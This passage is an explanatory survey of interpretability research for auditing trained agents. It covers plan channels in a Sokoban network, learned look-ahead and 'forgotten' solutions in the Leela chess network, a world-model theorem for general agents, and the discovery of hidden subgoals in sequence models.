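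The explanation also led to a way of improving the network. It had learned on boards of 10 × 10 squares, including the outer walls, and it failed a type of zigzag level on boards larger than 15 × 15 because values in the path channels faded as a path grew longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. Larger factors could make its plans chaotic. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, which is a little surprising if those kernels do most of the planning.

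#### Erasing the memory of a plan

To test how much the path channels matter, the researchers set a channel's previous values to zero at each step and let the network recompute the channel from the current picture. The channel could still respond to the board but could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next.

| Channels without memory | Drop in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
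| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |

Without the random selection, the larger drop for path channels could have come from their greater number. With equal numbers, erasing path channels still caused a drop about four times as large. This is good evidence that the network relies on the information these channels store, but it does not test whether each label is right.

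#### Editing single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels according to their labels and checked whether the agent made the intended move in 10,000 situations. They compared the results with those of edits based on probes from the earlier study.

| What they edited | Success with channels | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% ± 2.1 | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent movement | 53.2% ± 2.1 | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

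The channel edits did better in both rows, but the advantage is clear only for agent movement, since the margins of error overlap for box movement. The agent-movement scores are low partly because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and the agent-path channels have no effect then. Editing the next-action channels worked at least 98.9% of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because those channels come just before the output.

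#### Why the agent takes short routes

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not represent the length of a route, although the agent usually takes the shortest one. An auditor who saw only this behavior might conclude that the agent has learned to avoid the 0.1-point penalty for each step. The researchers built a board with one route of length 13 and another of length 7, and started the network with both routes two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter was two, it chose the shorter one.

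So the network tends to choose whichever route connects first. In ordinary play this is usually the shortest route, because paths grow at a limited speed. Choosing the first route over the shortest is harmless in Sokoban, but it is a clear example of how a policy's internal criterion can differ from the reward without this showing in ordinary play.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The evidence supports this well if search only requires building routes, discarding blocked ones and choosing between the rest. The conclusion is less convincing if search also requires comparing routes by their expected reward, because the network mainly compares activation strengths.

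### What remains unexplained

This account leaves 21 channels unlabelled, and many of its labels are approximate. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations with a linear formula based on the objects on the board and the moves that followed. For box-path channels, the predictions correlated with the actual values at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.21 when the formula used only the objects. Future moves clearly matter, but much of the variation remains unexplained. The researchers note that a linear formula cannot capture everything the channels do, such as representing routes that the network later rejects.

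The tidy pattern of the plan-extension kernels is also an average. Many individual kernels match it, but most differ, often by a shift or an extra square.

Some of the agent's behaviour has no explanation yet. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues do not know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the plan for no apparent reason, and the new plan is not always better.

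They found similar path channels and plan-extension kernels in four more networks of the same design, and competition between directions in most of them. It is less clear how far the findings extend to other designs and tasks. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network of a different type, and other researchers have found look-ahead in a chess network, but no one has shown that these networks use the same mechanism.

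### Predicting moves from the inside

An auditor can use a readable plan to predict what the agent will do. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well the channels predict moves using the AUC, the probability that a channel's value is higher in a randomly chosen case where the move happens than in one where it doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. The next-action channels scored close to 100%, but only for the next move. Short-term path channels scored high for moves up to ten steps ahead, and long-term channels scored high for later moves.

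Instead of reading the plan, an auditor could run a copy of the agent in a simulator and watch what it does. This would work very well in Sokoban, because the rules are simple and deterministic, and the auditor wouldn't have to understand any of the network's channels. It is harder in environments that the auditor cannot simulate accurately, since small errors can build up over many steps. Reading the plan requires no simulator, but it requires access to the activations and a reliable interpretation of them. It also matters when the auditor reads the plan, because early plans often contain routes that the network later abandons.

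### Why competent agents must encode a model

The plan-extension kernels encode where a push moves a box, so they contain part of a model of Sokoban, even though the agent was not explicitly trained to learn one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment.

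Their agent is a policy that receives a goal along with the history so far and returns an action. A simple goal is to reach one of a given set of states, either at the next step or eventually. The agent may also have to achieve several simple goals in order, or any one of several such sequences. The depth n is the length of the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less,

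P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy succeeds)

A world model, in this context, is a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state. The theorem states that someone who knows only the agent's policy can derive estimates with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with P = 0.8 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101. Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate. If an agent is guaranteed to succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy (δ = 0.9), and that guarantee holds up to depth 901, the error is also at most 0.06.

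#### A worked query

To obtain the estimates, Richens and colleagues give the agent either-or goals and observe which option it pursues. The idea can be illustrated with a button that opens a door with probability 0.7, after which the door closes again. An auditor who doesn't know this probability gives the agent a choice between two ways to succeed:

- step left, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times;
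- step right, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times.

With k = 6, the chance of success is 35% on the left and 65% on the right, so a competent agent steps right. With k = 7, it is 62% on the left and 38% on the right, so the agent steps left. The auditor can infer from this switch that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. Even an imperfect agent must make the same two choices if δ is below 0.38, because the wrong step would reduce its chance of success too much.

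An auditor normally infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the environment, but here the auditor is given the goal and infers the model. Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on trained agents and report that it recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the theorem's requirements.

#### Limits of the theorem

The theorem is about information in the policy as a whole. It does not show that a network stores the model in one place or uses it to plan, so an auditor can't use it to locate anything like a path channel.

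It also gives no useful bound for agents that are competent only at goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that even perfect choices about immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The bound is also loose for rare events. For a transition with P = 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101 could have an error of up to 0.0047, almost five times the probability, so a competent agent may have learned almost nothing about an unlikely accident.

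The proof assumes an agent that observes the full state and has a deterministic policy, and a finite environment with fixed probabilities in which every state can eventually lead to every other. Sokoban does not meet the last condition, because a box in a corner can never come out. The theorem also requires an agent that accepts many goals, and the Sokoban network has only one. The evidence that this network has learned a partial model of the game therefore comes from its weights and the experiments on them.

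## A chess network that looks ahead and sometimes ignores the result

Taufeeque and colleagues could follow much of a Sokoban plan through the network's weights. No one has explained a strong chess network in that much detail, but researchers have shown that one such network represents moves several turns ahead and uses them to choose its next move. But in some positions, the winning move ranks first midway through the network and not at the output. An auditor who knew only about the look-ahead would predict the wrong move in those positions.

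### Strong play without a search program

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The network's policy head gives each legal move a probability, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search program uses both to explore sequences of moves, but the policy also plays well without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites a bot that used only a Leela policy and reached ratings above 2,600 on Lichess. Those ratings are far higher than most amateurs' but lower than those of the best human players.

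Such a policy could rely on patterns in the current position, or it could work out what follows. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network can recognise this without computing any later moves. The training doesn't settle which method the network uses. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains that the developers of a newer Leela network trained its policy to match how often a search program had visited each move. The network therefore learned to reproduce the outcome of a search, by whatever means.

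In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, the system on which Leela is modelled, by training probes at each layer and at successive stages of training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the example of the bishop pair (having both bishops), which was clearest late in training, in the middle to late layers. AlphaZero had never seen human games, so it can't have copied the concept from them. But these probes test for concepts in the current position and don't show whether the network computes future moves.

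Leela's design makes it easier for researchers to look for future moves in its activations. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes this design, notes that the design lets researchers inspect a network square by square. Components called attention heads move information between squares. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers with 24 heads each. The network scores each move using only the final activations at the piece's starting and landing squares.

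### Copying activations from one position to another

In one of Jenner and colleagues' positions, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Counting each side's turn as one move, the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, the square h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

The researchers tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, as Mini and colleagues did between mazes:

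1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the position that spoils this move, run the network again and save its activations.
3. Run the original position once more, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

A large fall shows that the replaced activations carried information that differs between the two positions and affects the choice. To target look-ahead, the researchers selected changes to the position that had a large effect on Leela's choice but hardly affected a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. In the example, the change was on h6. Patching h6 had the largest effect in an early layer, h4 became important in the middle layers, and g6 dominated in the late ones.

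Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Across all their puzzles, patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

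The second line of evidence comes from the attention heads. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 weights that set how much information passes from one square to another. In a head labelled L12H12, the researchers set to zero the single weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the researchers stopped the heads for the third move's piece from passing on information from that move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

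The third line of evidence comes from a probe trained to predict where the third move would land, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. The patching results show that the network also uses this information.

### How the puzzles were chosen

These results apply to a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept only puzzles in which the weak network gave each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each at least 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

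Selecting puzzles this way makes sense for showing that look-ahead exists, but not for measuring how often the network uses it in ordinary games. The selection also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, against 47% of the original puzzles. In the other 17%, most effects were weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of that head's weights combined.

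More importantly for an audit, the researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so their data could not include a case in which look-ahead finds the right move but the network plays another. They state that they studied one line of play per position and did not test whether the network compares several.

### Longer and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice of move in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move better than chance but with low accuracy, so seven moves is probably close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

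Cruz also found signs that the network considers more than one line. In 609 positions, Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines.

The importance of a future move depends heavily on which moves share a landing square. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's landing square and when checkmate is near, while another head is more active in longer lines without checkmate. Patching gave no evidence that the opponent's replies play a direct role when they land on squares of their own, although probes could partly predict them. Cruz acknowledges that these experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

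### Reading the preferred move at each layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the puzzles that the earlier selection had left out. They used the logit lens, which applies a network's output head to the activations of an earlier layer to show what the network would output if it stopped there. Leela rescales its activations after every step, so the researchers could not connect an early layer directly to the output. Instead, they removed every later layer's contribution but kept the rescaling. The method has no trained parts that could push the earlier layers' outputs towards the final answer.

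The resulting policies are weak at first but play meaningful chess. In a tournament among them, the rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the complete network. (The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.) The preferred move often changes along the way. In one puzzle, the solution is a knight sacrifice that leads to checkmate on the next turn:

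| Move | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g3 (solution) | 27% | 19% | 28% | 49% | 88% |
| Queen to g1 | 23% | 49% | 3% | 2% | under 1% |
| Rook to h6 | 3% | 9% | 52% | 10% | under 1% |

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the solution ranks first at some earlier layer but not at the output. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, where the network ends on the right move. They also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes.

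With many layers to check, a solution could rank first at one of them by luck. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward block, the last stage before the output heads, must have displaced it.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network drops these solutions because its look-ahead fails. They repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and the single weight in L12H12 again had an outsized effect.

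They also tested whether the midway solution depends on look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the solution ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the look-ahead connection in L12H12 and a similar one in another head removed the solution from first place in 44.4% of these puzzles. Cutting the strongest other connection in each head did so in 7.5%. The experiment establishes that the solution depends on look-ahead in 44.4% of the puzzles, but the true share may be higher because the information can take other routes.

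| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 90% | 79% |
| Median probability of the solution, second-to-last layer | 47% | 26% |
| Median probability of the solution, output | 80% | 16% |
| Average estimated chance of winning before the move | 63% | 22% |
| Average estimated chance of winning after the solution | 89% | 76% |

The forgotten solutions are mostly aggressive. About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and most of the correct moves are captures, checks or both. In 68% of cases, the network chooses a quiet move instead.

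### Evidence for a preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network has learned a general preference for safety, which usually helps but is wrong in these positions. They measured such preferences with the scoring terms of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for concepts such as king safety. For a concept c, a layer's preference is the average change in c over all legal moves m, weighted by the layer's probabilities π:

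preference = Σ π(m) × (change in c after m)

Suppose one move improves king safety by 0.4 and another reduces it by 0.6. A layer that gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% has a king-safety preference of 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. On 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while the late layers increasingly favoured a safe king and fewer threats from the opponent.

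To change this preference, the researchers calculated which direction in the activations would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added a step in that direction at every square in layer 13. On 10,000 general puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Steps in random directions had much less effect. The calculated step also recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

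This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it does not show that the change only uncovers solutions the network had already found. With the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, and the published percentages imply that these account for a little under half of the 519 gains. Puzzles are designed to reward aggressive moves, so any push towards such moves should help somewhat. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the safety concepts are just proxies for captures, checks and sacrifices. This explained part of the effect, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than it would predict.

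*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, by a separate group (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar error in a newer Leela network. The researchers broke the network's computation into thousands of simpler features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8% and ranked it second. When the researchers switched off a feature that detects the player's own pawn on g2, a pawn that has no part in the checkmate, the probability rose to 90.6%.

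They conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence. The jump is striking, but their explanation of it is less well supported, since changing two later features in the proposed chain moved the probabilities by less than four percentage points. The evidence also comes from a single detailed case.

### From a mechanism to a choice

In many of the forgotten puzzles, Leela computes the third move and this computation affects its choice, yet it still misses the short checkmate. Before these results, an auditor who knew about the computation and its effect might reasonably have expected Leela to find such checkmates. But a causal effect on a move's probability can be too small to change which move ranks first. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the look-ahead connection clearly lowered the solution's probability, from 5.8% to 1.0%, but Leela would not have played the solution even with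 the connection intact.

If a network fails a test, an auditor also can't conclude that it lacks the ability, because a small internal change may make it give the right answer.

However, there is a good case that the network isn't ignoring a solution. In forgotten puzzles, its value head gives an average winning chance of only 22% before the move. The 76% estimate comes from a separate run on the position after the move. A single run may therefore represent the key moves of a line without establishing that the line wins. Most possible sacrifices in ordinary games lose a piece, so discounting an uncertain one is often sensible. The final layer also improves play overall, adding about 600 rating points in the tournament. On this view, the network uses look-ahead as one piece of evidence among several and sometimes weighs them badly.

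This reply seems right about the word "ignoring", but it doesn't solve the auditor's problem. The network's moves are also still errors by the standard of its own training. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it placed an average of 93.1% of its visits on the solution. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct the general preference.

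The complete engine is much less affected than the policy. It played the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when its normal search was limited to 8 evaluated positions, and in 99.1% when the limit was 2,048. Auditing the policy alone would therefore make the engine look weaker than it is, and tests of the full engine could miss the policy's failures. High average strength is also only limited reassurance if an opponent can seek out the positions the engine plays badly, as trained opponents have done with Go programs.

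A further experiment could test more directly whether look-ahead determines the network's move. Sandmann and colleagues have 7,460 forgotten puzzles, each paired with a slightly altered position in which the solution is worse. An auditor could use a strong engine to select the pairs in which the sacrifice wins in one position and fails in the other, then reduce the network's preference for safety in both. If look-ahead then determines the move, the network should sacrifice only where the sacrifice wins, whereas if the change just makes the network more aggressive, it should sacrifice in both positions. The auditor could then copy only the look-ahead information from one position to the other and check whether the network's move changes to match.

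To find out how often look-ahead decides the move, the auditor would have to repeat that last step on random game positions, including those where the network errs. The sample should also include unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a different network, which plays without search and is rated 2,750 at standard chess, drops closer to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces.

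## Subgoals hidden in the activations of a sequence model

The Sokoban and chess experiments looked for future moves inside a network, but an agent may also have a subgoal, such as reaching a certain place, that stays the same over many moves. In December 2025, a team at Google reported finding such subgoals in networks trained only to predict other agents' actions. The team then trained a second network to detect, without labels, when one subgoal ends and the next begins. The team could check the results because it had designed the subgoals. An auditor who doesn't know the subgoals has a much harder task, because behaviour alone rarely shows how an agent divides up its work.

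### One route, eight divisions

Suppose an agent moves right, right, up, up. One skill could end and another begin at any of the three points between moves, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to divide the route into skills. For example, the route could be one skill of four moves, two skills of two moves each, or four skills of one move each. All eight divisions reproduce the route exactly.

Many methods for discovering skills look for the division of recorded behaviour into skills that best reproduces that behaviour. In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that many divisions often do this equally well, including one skill per route and one skill per step. They add a preference for divisions with short descriptions. The description length, in bits, is the average number of skills per route multiplied by the entropy of the skills, which is the average number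 of bits needed to name one.

Suppose the recordings contain four equally common routes: four moves right, four moves up, two right then two up, and two up then two right.

| Division | Skills per route | Bits per skill | Cost | Different skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move per skill | 4 | 1 | 4 bits | 2 |
| Two moves per skill | 2 | 1 | 2 bits | 2 |
| Whole route as one skill | 1 | 2 | 2 bits | 4 |

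The cost rules out single moves but leaves the other two options tied. Two-move skills would have the lowest cost if it also included the length of the skills' descriptions. Jiang and colleagues leave that length out and rely on the tendency of neural network training to find simple solutions.

The method reportedly finds skills that help agents learn new tasks faster. This is a good reason to use it when building an agent, but it doesn't show that an existing agent divides its work in the same way.

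Some skills may not appear in the recordings. If a skill starts in one run out of 1,000, 1,000 independent test runs have a 37% chance of missing it, and 3,000 runs have a 5% chance. If the tests never include the situation that triggers it, more runs do not help. The skill is still in the parameters, but a probe trained on activations from runs that missed it has no examples of it.

### When learned skills collapse or overlap

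Even when an agent has separate slots for skills, they may not contain anything an auditor would recognise as a skill. Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced the best-known example, option-critic, in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016). The designer chooses only the number of options, and training adjusts their sub-policies, their termination functions and the choice between them, all to increase the return.

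Some of the resulting options were easy to interpret. In a grid with four rooms, they tended to end near doorways. In Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for moving up and the other for moving down. Bacon and colleagues also found that training tends to make options shorter, which they expected because an agent can solve any task by choosing one action at a time. To counteract this, they added a small margin in favour of continuing the current option. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes a similar remedy, a "deliberation cost", which lets a new option replace the current one only if it is better by a set amount.

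Options can also collapse in the opposite way. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes agents in which one option never ends and covers the entire task. In both cases, the agent is effectively an ordinary one without skills.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, returned to the four-room grid to find out why option-critic agents do better with more options. They forced every option to end after a single step, so that no skill could last. The average number of steps to the goal still fell from 963 with one option to 122 with eight, almost the same as when the agents learned when to end each option (963 to 117).

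They attribute the benefit to redundancy. With the original settings, the update multiplies an action's estimated advantage by 250, so an advantage of only 0.032 can raise its probability from 25% to more than 99.9%. The option then almost never tries anything else in that state. In one version of the task, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options there were. But the share of states in which every option was stuck on a wrong action fell from 59% with one option to 3.9% with eight. If the options had failed independently, it would have been 1.5% with eight.

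These options are therefore more like eight flawed attempts at the whole task than eight separate skills. An auditor who named an option after the places where it was active might only be describing where the others fail. When Liu and Jing restored exploration within the options, a single option was enough, and in another version of the task the average fell from 307 steps to 55. Their test for stuck states only works where the correct actions are known, as in a small grid, but exploration also made one option sufficient in versions that used neural networks.

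A designer can avoid some of this ambiguity by stating what the skills are for. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play NetHack, a long dungeon game, with five stated rewards for exploring the map, returning to earlier levels, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. The agent's upper level chooses a weight for each reward and how long the lower level pursues the mixture. Anyone can read the weights, but they show only what the lower level was trained to pursue, not whether it succeeds. Matthews and colleagues caution against assuming that such an agent reasons over long periods. Changing how much the upper level valued distant rewards had little effect, and they suggest the hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration.

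A designer can also write the upper level as rules, as in the Seaquest agent described in the next section. An outside auditor usually gets an agent without rules or named rewards and has to look for subgoals in its activations.

### Predicting agents with unlabelled subgoals

The Google team did this in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025). An autoregressive model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as a language model does with text. In this paper, the sequences were recordings of expert agents that had to visit coloured squares in a particular order.

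| | Grid world | Simulated four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 7 × 7 squares, 8 colours, 4 walls | 4 × 4 squares, 4 colours, 1 wall |
| Action | A step in one of four directions | Forces on eight joints |
| Subgoal | Visit a certain pair of colours in order | Visit a certain colour |
| Training courses | 3 subgoals | 3 subgoals |
| Test course | 6 subgoals | 4 subgoals |

The recordings contained what each agent observed and did, but no rewards, subgoals or descriptions of the course. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on the grid-world recordings and a type of recurrent network on the robot recordings. The networks learned to predict the next action and, as a secondary task, the next observation. The test courses were longer than the training courses, and none of their transitions between subgoals had appeared in training.

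### Reading the subgoal

Both networks have a residual stream, a vector of activations that passes from layer to layer. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its result to it. Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the expert's current subgoal from this vector at every layer of the six-layer grid-world network.

Probe accuracy rose from about 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. Guessing among the four subgoals would give roughly 25%. The probes also gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as a run went on. This makes sense, because an agent heading to red may start with the same moves as one heading to green. No observer could tell them apart at that stage, so even a perfect probe would not reach 100%.

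It is therefore hard to judge whether 50% is high or low. An auditor should compare it with the best possible guess from the same observations. Training a second probe on the raw observations would show how much the network's processing contributed to the result. Bush and colleagues made this comparison in their Sokoban experiments.

The probes show that the network has information about the subgoal the recorded expert was trying to reach. That subgoal becomes part of the network's own policy only when someone lets the network act on its predictions.

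### Changing the subgoal

To see whether they could control the network through its activations, the researchers changed the residual stream at one layer:

e ← e + Ue

Here e is the vector of activations and U is a matrix. Each subgoal has its own matrix, trained on labelled recordings while the network's parameters were kept fixed.

Suppose e has two activations, and U adds half of the second to the first. Then U changes (1, 2) to (2, 2) but leaves (1, 0) the same. The size of the change depends on the current activations, whereas Mini and colleagues subtracted the same cheese vector at every step in a maze.

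Kobayashi and colleagues then let the networks act and switched on the matrices in the order of the test course. The networks completed these longer, unfamiliar courses at a high rate, without any change to their parameters.

Changing the subgoal worked best near the middle of the network. Probes could still read the subgoal at the last layer, although their accuracy fell somewhat near the output in the grid-world networks trained longest. The researchers suggest that a network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a specific action. By the last layer, it would have mostly chosen the action, which would explain why changing the subgoal there has little effect. This is plausible, but they do not test it separately.

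An auditor who picks a layer by probe accuracy alone could therefore pick one that is too late for the intervention. If the behaviour then stays the same, the auditor might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the subgoal.

The successful intervention doesn't show that the network normally relies on the information the probes read, either. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues edited the plan using the probes' own weights, but here the researchers trained the matrices directly to produce the right actions, so a matrix could work through information other than what the probes read. It could even supply some of the behaviour itself, although limits on the grid-world matrices make this less likely. The matrices also generally worked better in networks that had trained for longer, which is some evidence that they draw on what the networks had learned.

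### Finding the switches without labels

So far, the researchers had used labels to train the matrices and to choose when to apply each one. They next trained a metacontroller, a second network that has to work out both for itself. The original network stays frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change. At each step, the metacontroller works as follows:

1. An encoder reads the network's activations and proposes a new code, a list of eight numbers. During training, it also receives a summary of the whole recording, including what happens later.
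2. A switching gate produces a value b between 0 and 1, using only the present and the past.
3. The metacontroller mixes the new code with the previous one.
4. A decoder turns the result into a matrix U, which changes the residual stream as before.

The encoder needs the later steps of the recording because the agent's first few moves may fit several subgoals. If the agent later reaches red, the encoder can assign "go to red" to the earlier steps as well.

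The mixing formula is

z(t) = b × new code + (1 − b) × z(t−1)

Take one of the eight numbers, with a previous value of 0.8 and a new value of −0.4:

| b | z(t) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.776 | Almost entirely the old code |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | An even mixture |
| 0.98 | −0.376 | Almost entirely the new code |

A subgoal can last for many steps, so b has to stay very close to 0 between switches. If b stayed at 0.02, only 36% of the old code would remain after 50 steps.

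Training reduces the error in predicting the expert's next action, plus a penalty for the information in the proposed code. A code drawn at random from the standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, has no penalty. For one number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 3.8, which the researchers multiply by a weight α that sets its strength. When the gate is closed, the metacontroller doesn't use the proposed code, so the encoder can avoid the penalty by sending random numbers. It has to incur the penalty only when the gate opens. This favours few switches, to codes that remain useful for a long time.

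### How well the switches match

After training, the gate was almost always close to 0 or 1, and it switched when the true subgoal changed. Kobayashi and colleagues call the match essentially perfect. They illustrate it with three runs from each environment, and in a later analysis they judged by eye whether switches lined up. An auditor would want to know how often, across many runs, the gate missed a subgoal change or switched without one.

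They also tested whether a code keeps its meaning in other situations. They let the robot act on random codes, recorded which codes were active when it reached a particular colour, and inserted those codes in new layouts. Inserting a code at step 30 raised the share of runs that reached the intended colour from 23% to 36%. For a change of subgoal that never occurred in training, the share rose from 10% to 24%. The codes had an effect, but the robot still missed the intended colour in most runs. Some of the recorded codes may have been poor examples, because the researchers had generated them at random.

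The method failed when the researchers trained the original network and the metacontroller together. For most values of α, the gate switched once at the beginning and then stayed closed, so one code covered the whole run. This is much like the one-skill-per-route solution that Jiang and colleagues warn about. It probably happened because the original network could still change and learned to produce a complete route from a single opening code.

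To compare the two approaches, Kobayashi and colleagues varied α and plotted the information in the codes against the prediction error. With a frozen network, the curve had a jump at the point where the switches matched the subgoals, where a little extra information greatly reduced the error. The jump disappeared when the networks were trained together. This supports the claim that prediction training had already organised the frozen network around the subgoals.

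The jump could be useful to an auditor because finding it takes no labels. But the researchers drew each curve from a single pretrained network, because curves differ between networks and combining them would hide the jump. It is not yet known whether a clear jump would appear in an agent with dozens of overlapping subgoals.

### Reinforcement learning on the codes

The team developed the metacontroller mainly to help agents learn tasks with rare rewards. On the test courses, an agent received a reward of 1 for completing the whole course and nothing otherwise. The pretrained networks completed a course about once in a million attempts when they sampled one action at a time, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from.

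The researchers instead replaced the encoder with a new policy that receives only past and present activations. This policy chooses a code, and the frozen network acts under that code until the gate signals a switch. Reinforcement learning trains only the new policy. The researchers call this method internal reinforcement learning.

Choosing among codes makes it easier for the agent to succeed by chance. In a simplified case where every code reliably led to one of the four subgoals, random choices would complete the six-subgoal grid course once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts on average. The agent also makes only a few choices per run, so it can more easily learn which ones led to success.

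Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. Four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

- ordinary reinforcement learning on individual actions;
- CompILE, an earlier method for discovering skills from recordings;
- a metacontroller trained together with the original network;
- a metacontroller that had to choose a new code at every step.

The last of these started with a fairly high success rate but did not improve. In Liu and Jing's experiments, by contrast, forcing a new choice at every step made little difference. Lasting codes therefore seem to serve a function here that option-critic's options did not.

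Each environment had only one test course. The robot's published success rates are relative to that of the expert that produced the recordings, which completed the test course 70% of the time, so a relative score of 100% would mean that the robot completed 70% of its runs.

### Using the method for an audit

The metacontroller addresses a problem for auditors by proposing subgoals and boundaries without labels. But Kobayashi and colleagues could check its proposals only because they had built the recordings from four known subgoals. In another agent, the auditor would have to insert each code in many situations to find out what it does. The robot results suggest that many of the resulting labels would be unreliable.

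Another limitation is that the metacontroller worked better when the recordings were closer to ideal behaviour, so the researchers removed the randomness from the robot expert's actions. An auditor who did the same to an agent's actions would risk losing the unusual parts of its behaviour.

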